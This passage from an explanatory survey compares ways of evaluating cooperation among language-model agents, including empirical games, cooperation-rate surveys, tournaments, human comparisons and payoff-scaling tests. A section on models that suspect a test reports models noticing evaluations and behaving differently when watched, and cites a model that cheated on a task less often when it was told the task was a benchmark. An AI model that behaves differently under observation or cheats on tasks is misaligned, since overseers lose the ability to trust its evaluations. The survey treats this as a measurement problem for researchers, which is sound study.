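| **Models** | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 |
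| **Model that wrote the code** | ChatGPT-4o | One from the same provider | GPT-5.4 Mini |
| **Runs per condition** | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| **Aggression wins, starting with 4 of 12** | 4–19% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| **Same, with errors** | 15–37% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| **Aggression wins, starting with 8 of 12** | 35–66% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| **Same, with errors** | 41–63% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

If attitudes made no difference, aggression would win 33% of the time when starting with four aggressive players and 67% when starting with eight. Without errors, it won less often than this in every case except GLM-5.1 with a prompt that described a real-world scenario. The result has therefore held across two generations of models and several developers.

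Comparing R (tit-for-tat) with H (always defects) helps explain why errors matter so much. In a match of *T* rounds without errors, R outscores H once its share of the population passes 1/(2*T* − 3), which is 1/17 for ten rounds and only 1/1,997 for a thousand. With a 10% error rate, two copies of R keep copying each other's mistakes, so they cooperate only about half the time and average 2.25 points each per round. R then needs about 12% of the population to outscore H. The long matches in these studies strongly favour reciprocity, but errors remove much of that advantage.

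### What counts as a cooperative result

Zúñiga Bolívar mainly summarises the results by counting the combinations of model and prompt in which the cooperative attitude wins most often, starting from equal numbers and without errors. The count was ten of twelve in May and six of twelve in August. This makes the Chinese models look less cooperative, but the count is fragile. Neutral strategies behave almost exactly like cooperative ones, so once the aggressive players have gone, either attitude is about equally likely to take over. With the standard prompt, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's populations ended up cooperative 49% of the time, neutral 49% and aggressive 2%.

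A test in *Not a Monolith* confirms this. Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 rewrite the code for eight of the 75 strategies in each set. The count rose from six to nine, while the share of runs that aggression won changed by at most four percentage points. That share is the better measure. With the standard prompt, it averages 5% for both the Chinese and the Western models.

The August study also reports significant differences between developers, from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But all 500 runs for a model use the same 25 strategies per attitude, so the margin of error doesn't account for how much a new set of strategies might differ.

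Prompt style affects the results about as much as the choice of model. The researchers compared a standard prompt, a "refine" prompt that had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and a "prose" prompt that described a situation such as a trade negotiation without mentioning game theory. Starting from eight aggressive players, aggression won this often:

| Model | Standard | Prose | Refine |
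|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 57% | 38% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes in the May study that the provider correlates most strongly with the outcome. That seems too strong, since refining the strategies changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's result by 47 points, while the four models in that study differed by 24 points under the standard prompt.

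The payoffs that Willis and colleagues published for ChatGPT-4o show how a prompt can change the game between attitudes:

| Payoff per round | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard prompt:** aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Standard prompt:** cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| **Refine prompt:** aggressive | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| **Refine prompt:** cooperative | 2.53 | 2.99 |

With the standard prompt, users face a kind of stag hunt, because each does best by matching the other's attitude. Cooperation is payoff-dominant, and it is also risk-dominant because it is the better choice whenever more than 22% of partners are cooperative. With the refine prompt, cooperation is the better response to either attitude, so the aggressive equilibrium disappears.

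The refined aggressive strategies are also less aggressive. When two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's refined aggressive strategies play each other, they earn 2.43 a round, compared with 1.00 under the standard prompt. Refining raises the share of wins by aggressive strategies from 12% to 59%, but if neutral populations earn close to 3, the average payoff across all final populations falls only from about 2.8 to 2.7. Win rates alone therefore make the refined strategies look much worse for the population than they are.

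### Why some studies find the opposite

The same research group's later study of 9,216 coded strategies found that selfish prompts took over in large groups. The number of players in each game explains the contrast with the small Moran populations better than population size or the selection method, the two possibilities Zúñiga Bolívar raises. The later study kept the number of users and the imitation rule fixed, yet welfare collapsed when the groups grew. In a two-player match, a player can withhold cooperation from the one partner who defected, but in a group of 64, withholding a contribution also punishes everyone who cooperated.

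*CoopEval* provides the clearest evidence that reciprocity matters, because the same six models played the same games with and without repetition. Switching reduced cooperation in one-shot games and increased it in repeated ones. A finding that selection favours defection in a one-shot game therefore doesn't contradict a finding that it favours cooperation in a thousand-round game.

Starting shares can matter just as much. The "balanced" Moran populations have four players with each attitude, but neutral strategies mostly act like cooperative ones, so about two thirds of the players begin as cooperators. Even in the "biased" populations, a third do. With ChatGPT-4o's standard strategies, that share is almost exactly the break-even point, where each attitude earns about 1.94 a round. Aggression won 66% of those runs, in line with its starting share. A smaller cooperative minority would start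 at a disadvantage.

The rule for copying others affects how strongly payoffs influence which attitudes spread. In the Moran process, a player's chance of being copied is proportional to its payoff. In the balanced ChatGPT-4o population, cooperative players initially earn 2.47 and aggressive ones 2.08, so a cooperative player is 19% more likely to be copied. If everybody received an extra 10 points a round, the advantage would shrink to 3%, although nobody's incentives would have changed. The Fermi rule and replicator dynamics depend on payoff differences and would be unaffected. With only twelve players, an attitude can easily die out by chance, and it never returns because the Moran simulations have no mutation.

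Lastly, the studies compare different kinds of candidates. *CoopEval* compares models that all have the same selfish goal, while the Moran studies compare instructions given to one model. A finding that users would abandon GPT-4o therefore doesn't show whether they would abandon aggressive prompts. Removing one candidate can also change the winner, and Huynh and colleagues found that a small change in population size can do the same in the collective-risk game.

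### Making the forecast testable

None of these studies has observed real users switching between agents. Their results are conditional forecasts, and most leave out conditions needed to test them. A simulation of 1,000 steps doesn't specify whether a step is a day or a year, and developers may replace every model in the table before the population settles.

To make a testable forecast, researchers would specify the available agents, their starting shares, the size of the groups, and how often users reconsider their choice of agent. They would then predict a measurable quantity by a given date, such as the average payoff or the share of deals completed, with a margin of error. They should publish the forecast before collecting the data, then compare its accuracy with that of simpler predictions, such as that nothing changes or that users move to the cheapest model. If the simulation is no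 more accurate than these, its equilibrium is of little practical use.

A small experiment could test the main assumptions. Participants could choose an agent to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for them, see what the other agents earned, and switch if they wished. The researchers would estimate the copying rule from the first half of the experiment and use it to predict the second. With the *CoopEval* payoffs and an 80% chance of another round, they could start some populations with 15% tit-for-tat and others with 40%, with the rest always defecting. The theory predicts that large populations will end up defecting if they start at 15% and cooperating if they start at 40%. If both reached the same outcome, something other than payoffs would be causing participants to switch.

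Varying the chance of another round can test why agents cooperate. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation between self-interested players only if that chance is at least 50%. Tewolde and colleagues tried 70%, 80% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma and found little difference, which is consistent with the theory. If the chance were 30%, agents that cooperate for strategic reasons should stop. Agents that continued would be cooperating out of habit, and a forecast based on their incentives would be unreliable even if it had been right so far.

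## Comparison with other ways of evaluating cooperation

Most published claims about the cooperativeness of language models are based on simpler methods than an empirical game. These methods usually require fewer resources, and some provide information that a payoff table can't.

### Cooperation rates in standard games

The simplest method is to have models play well-known games and count how often they choose the cooperative option. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* does this for 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, making 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games concern cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The cooperation rate in these ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for coordination and strategic depth varied much less.

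Newer models were sometimes more cooperative than older ones and sometimes less:

| Line of models | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Mini models** (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| **Google's Flash models** (Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

These six models all faced the same pool of partners, so the reversals are fairly convincing, but they don't amount to a trend for each company. Among the larger models, cooperation fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. It fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that upgrades the model behind its purchasing agent should therefore test the agent again.

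The range from 1.5% to 71.5% is harder to interpret because the models at the two ends had different partners. Sixteen cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played both one another and scripted strategies. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy.

The survey reports enough detail to estimate how much partners' behavior affects a model's score. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. The figures for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in only 50%. If both models had faced partners that cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of 32. This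 probably overcorrects, since Opus earned some of its partners' cooperation by cooperating itself. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so its partners' behavior can't explain its low score.

An average cooperation rate also doesn't show when a model cooperates. Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round and in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, 54% of ninth rounds and no tenth rounds. It therefore resembles E, the program that plays tit-for-tat but defects at the end. According to the survey, Opus seems to cooperate for its own sake, but it may simply not have reasoned backwards from the last round.

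Another weakness is the definition of cooperation. In the survey's commons game, each player takes up to 50 units from a shared resource, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 70. Under the rules as stated, two players who take 35 each do as well as they can together, and a player who takes less gives up points without helping anyone. Yet the survey describes the social optimum as a harvest well below 70.

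The whole survey cost $1,950, or about 4 cents a trial. A payoff table for one such game, with 200 matches for each of the nine models' 45 pairings, would cost about $2,800 even if every model were as expensive as Opus 4.6. Measuring only cooperation rates therefore saves a modest amount for simple games, though it would save more for long negotiations.

### Why the same models defected in CoopEval

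Tewolde and colleagues found almost no cooperation when models played social dilemmas once, except from the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which took part in both studies, cooperated 69% and 57% of the time in the survey.

Repetition explains much of the difference. The survey's prisoner's dilemmas lasted ten rounds, so cooperating early could bring benefits later. Repetition also made the models in CoopEval far more cooperative, even though they were still instructed to act selfishly. It seems to have mattered for Google's models in the survey too, since Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, when cooperation could no longer affect later rounds.

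Claude's behaviour needs a further explanation, because Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32% of last rounds. The most likely explanation is the difference in instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, while the survey's prompt described the rules and asked for a choice. Tests of different goals were planned for the survey but not run at scale. In the collective-risk game described earlier, a selfish goal was enough to make Claude Haiku 4.5 stop contributing when contributions were useless. But Claude may also have been repaying earlier cooperation, since players in a last round have a history, unlike players in a one-shot game.

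The mix of games probably matters less when games are played only once, because the newer models defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot prisoner's dilemma too. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Gemini 3 Flash defected in the one-shot games with or without it. The mix matters more in repeated games. There, models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which is simple and presumably common in their training data, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected from the first round in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

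A small experiment could settle the question by having the same models play a one-shot and a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each with and without the instruction to maximise their own points. Until somebody runs it, neither study justifies a general claim that current models are cooperative or uncooperative.

### Tournaments against classic strategies

In a tournament, every model faces the same list of scripted opponents. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* used 240 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some games lasted 50 rounds, a length the players knew in advance, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The researchers repeated each pairing 20 times, so a model made 240,000 decisions in the 50-round games alone.

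They report that the models performed at least as well as the best classic strategies. The models tended to cooperate first, punish defection and sometimes forgive it. But part of the evidence is the number of wins and the difference between the two players' scores, which are poor measures of success in a prisoner's dilemma. R (tit-for-tat) can never outscore its partner, because it defects only after its partner has defected, while H (always defects) can never score less than its partner. A tournament that counts wins will therefore favour H, even though a pair of R players earns three times as much as a pair of H players. Axelrod's tournaments avoided this problem by adding up points.

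The study also tested how quickly players adapt when their opponent switches strategy halfway through. In its results table, the best model took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4, but its introduction states that the models adapt more slowly than people. Only ten people took part, so the experiment would be weak evidence even without this contradiction.

A tournament against scripts gives one row of a payoff table, averaged over all the columns. It can't show how two models would treat each other, and if many of the scripts are similar, the average gives their shared strategy too much weight, as any uniform average does with clones. Some tournaments enter models and scripts together, which brings them closer to an empirical game. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven such tournaments, in which models from OpenAI, Google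 and Anthropic made more than 30,000 decisions.

### Partners the agents have not met

Developers can tune an agent to do well against a published list of scripted partners. Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent test environments from DeepMind, prevents this by keeping the test partners out of training. After training, evaluators place the agents under test in a group with unfamiliar background players and record the tested agents' average payoff. The tested agents are the majority of the group in some scenarios and the minority in others.

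The three programs show how much the background players matter. Suppose that groups of five play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with every player meeting every other:

| Average payoff of the tested program | Four copies and one H | One copy among four A | One copy among four R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** (tit-for-tat) | 2.48 | 3 | 3 |
| **A** (always cooperates) | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| **H** (always defects) | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |

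H does worst when most of the group are its own copies and best when it is a visitor among players that always cooperate. A high score with unfamiliar partners may therefore mean that the agent exploited them. Reporting the background players' payoffs as well would show whether it did.

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, applied the same idea to language models. Agents had to find mutual gains with varied partners in scenarios written in ordinary language, from negotiation to collective action. The organisers concluded that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably in new situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Those agents are two years old, so newer ones may not share these weaknesses.

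An empirical game can use the same safeguard. The analyst publishes part of the strategy population, keeps the rest secret, and checks whether an agent's regret is similar against both parts. The secret strategies have to be replaced periodically, since developers learn about them from the results. Whoever chooses them also influences the outcome as much as whoever chooses the strategies in a payoff table.

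### Comparison with people

Human players provide a reference point that doesn't depend on game theory. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used data from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. In every game, the payoff was 10 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. The payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone varied across the 121 games, which included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games in which cooperating was always best.

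People cooperated 48% of the time. Among three small open models, Llama cooperated 40% of the time, Qwen 57% and Mistral 72%. Llama's and Qwen's averages were about equally close to people's, but Llama cooperated in roughly the same games as people did, while Qwen mostly followed the Nash equilibrium. Qwen cooperated more than people because cooperation is the equilibrium choice in many of the 121 games.

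Llama's resemblance to people also depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for a single letter, its choices looked almost random. It showed the human pattern clearly only after they guided it through the reasoning and used a second model to discard illogical answers. The result therefore describes Llama combined with that procedure, and a company that deployed Llama with a simpler prompt would be using a different agent from the one tested.

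Comparisons between models and people can mislead if the two played under different rules. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares its models' cooperation rates with a human average of about 37% for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although its models played ten rounds. The one-shot games in CoopEval are a fairer match, and there the newer models cooperated far less than people. In the last round of a repeated game, however, people cooperate 10 to 20% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. Models can therefore look more or less cooperative than people, depending on the round compared.

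Models and people may also find the same games difficult. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), people made the theoretically prescribed choice less often as games became more complex (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was nearly the same for the dense models, which use all their parameters for every word (−0.40 to −0.42), but weaker for GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers (−0.18). Human data may therefore become a worse guide to models' mistakes as models get better at reasoning. People are a reference point rather than a target, since a developer may want an agent that cooperates more reliably than people do.

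### Testing component properties

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that another prisoner's dilemma experiment is unlikely to help. Classic games are so simple that their results may not carry over to real situations, but complex scenarios make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Results are also sensitive to framing, as mentioned earlier.

Tilli proposes to test agents for the properties that make them cooperate or fail to. Examples are whether an agent can predict how others will respond, keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, and punishes those who break norms, and how easily others can exploit it. This requires research that measures whether a given agent has a property, using many different tasks so that the result doesn't depend too much on any single wording, and research that establishes how the property affects what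 happens when agents interact.

Component tests are more useful than a payoff table when a developer wants to fix an agent. A payoff table might show that an agent does badly against hard bargainers, while component tests could show whether it misjudges their limits or concedes under pressure. Adding an agent is also less work with component tests, because the new agent takes the tests once and doesn't have to play all the others. Adding an eleventh agent to a two-player payoff table requires eleven new pairings, including self-play.

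Empirical games work with any simulator that produces a payoff for each player. An analyst could use email negotiations or a simulated market instead of a prisoner's dilemma, so the proposal is less of an objection to the method than it first appears. The difficult part is assigning the payoffs, since a realistic task may not have an obvious score.

A payoff table also captures something that separate tests can miss, which is how agents' properties combine. Each entry in the table can be split into four parts:

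$$u(s,t) = m + a_s + b_t + c_{s,t}$$

Here *m* is the average of the whole table, $a_s$ is how far program *s*'s average payoff across all partners is above or below *m*, and $b_t$ is how far the average payoff against partner *t* is above or below *m*. The remainder, $c_{s,t}$, is the *interaction*, the part specific to that pair. For R, A and H, differences between the programs' own averages account for 2% of the variation in payoffs, differences between partners for 74%, and interactions for 24%. Because a developer choosing a program can't choose its partners, we can set aside the 74%. Interactions make up 93% of the remaining variation.

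H earns 1.6 less than R when the partner is R, because R retaliates. If we gave each program a single score and added the scores up, we would miss this and wrongly conclude that H earns 0.17 more than R against every partner, and that defectors would take over a population of R.

An evaluator who tests components could add a rule that retaliation cancels the gains from defecting, but would have to run matches between agents to find and check such rules. Tilli accepts simulations as a way to test whether agents with known properties behave together as predicted. The two approaches then complement each other, since component tests produce predictions for particular pairings and matches show where those predictions fail.

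Asking models about their own properties is a shortcut that doesn't work. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured models' behaviour in nine evaluations and had the models predict their own results. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The predictions evidently reflected a rough theory of how AI assistants behave rather than any special knowledge of the model itself, so a questionnaire about cooperativeness would mostly measure that theory.

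### How much the wording matters

Tilli's point about framing applies to every method here, including empirical games, and has concerned researchers since the early experiments. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Heydari and Lore, 2024) examined how models' choices depend on a game's structure and the context in which it is presented. Changing the story is an imperfect test, though, because a different story can give a player a good reason to act differently, such as when the other player is a business rival instead of a friend.

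*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* avoids this problem by multiplying every payoff by the same number. This changes no best response and no equilibrium, so a player that cared only about the stated payoffs should behave exactly as before. Pairs of copies of five models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages, with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000:

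| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one payoff scale and the most cooperative at another. A survey using a single set of payoffs could have ranked it first or last. Averaging over models would have hidden much of the effect of scale, because some models cooperated more as the payoffs grew and others cooperated less.

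Each prompt told the model that it was either cooperative or selfish, and these instructions had equally odd effects. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish, and at the two smallest scales all five models did. The game's story was a criminal interrogation, so a model told it was cooperative may have thought this meant helping the police, but that wouldn't explain why the effect reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini. A developer can't assume, without testing, that an instruction to cooperate will work.

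These results don't rule out measuring cooperation, but they mean an analyst should vary the payoff scale, the language and the story as well as the wording of the prompt. If an agent's ranking holds across these variations, it probably reflects more than how the game was presented.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects that nothing real is at stake. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this or acted on it, but a ten-round game with numbered payoffs looks much more like a test than most tasks do.

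Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could complete by cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

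Awareness of being tested could make a model either more or less cooperative. A model might cooperate more to look good if it suspects a safety test, or defect if it suspects a game theory exercise, because defection is the textbook answer. Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

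An analyst could copy peralice's method and estimate the payoff table twice, with and without a sentence saying that the matches are a benchmark. A large difference would show that the results can't be trusted outside the test. A small difference would be less informative, because the sentence would add little if the model already treated the matches as a test. It is much harder to make the model treat the stakes as real. The best approximation may be to start each match from the record of a real negotiation and let the agent continue it.

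### Predicting behaviour outside the test

A measurement of disposition should help to predict what an agent will do in untested situations. Za, Panos and Čuhel tried this with seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They used one method to observe a model in five to ten scenarios and then forecast its behaviour in others. The forecasts explained 51% of the variance on average (R² = 0.51) and 70% in the best case.

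An R² of 0.51 is impressive for so few observations, but the forecasts are still rough. Their typical error is √0.49, or 70%, of the error from always guessing the average. A developer could use them to decide which agents need more testing, though they would be a weak basis for promising a customer that an agent won't defect.

Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different models. Evaluators therefore have to fit predictions to each model and, because of the reversals between generations, refit them after each release. The finding about self-recognition is more encouraging, because a feature of the situation predicted behaviour better than the partner's label did. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a copy of themselves.

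All of these forecasts use behavior in one game-theoretic scenario to predict behavior in another, and even that can fail. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that a model's cooperation rate was a poor predictor of how much it demanded in bargaining games. The paper isn't entirely consistent on this, since it also reports that Anthropic's models, which cooperated most, demanded 32 to 41% of the total, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. But a company that wants a negotiator should test negotiation rather than infer the result from a prisoner's dilemma.

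Generalizing from games to realistic work is a larger step, and the survey leaves open whether the dispositions carry over to conversations with real economic stakes. To find out, researchers could score a set of agents in an empirical game, give the same agents a realistic task such as buying supplies by email, and check whether the scores predict which agents reach good agreements and which get exploited. They would need a fairly large set, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with nine agents, and about 0.40 with 25. Models from the same developer often behave alike, so the real thresholds are higher. The researchers should also check whether the game predicts any better than a general test of ability, because stronger models may do well in both the game and the task for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

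### Which method suits which question

| Question | Suitable method | Work needed to add an agent | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a new version of a model change its behaviour? | Cooperation rates with fixed games, prompts and partners | One set of games | The average hides when and with whom the model cooperates |
| How does an agent respond to a known strategy? | Tournament against scripts | One series of matches per script | Counting wins rewards agents that take more than their partner |
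| Can an agent cope with strangers? | Held-out partners | One series of matches per background group | A high score may come from exploiting them |
| Does a model behave as people do? | The same games with human players | One set of games, if human data exist | Averages can match when the choices in each game don't |
| Why does an agent cooperate or fail to? | Tests of component properties | One set of tests | Properties can combine in unexpected ways |
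| Which agent does best among these partners, and would users switch to it? | Empirical game | Matches with every agent in the table | A missing strategy or another equilibrium can reverse the answer |
| Will the result hold in real use? | Realistic tasks, compared with predictions made in advance | One set of tasks, often expensive | The agent may recognise the test |
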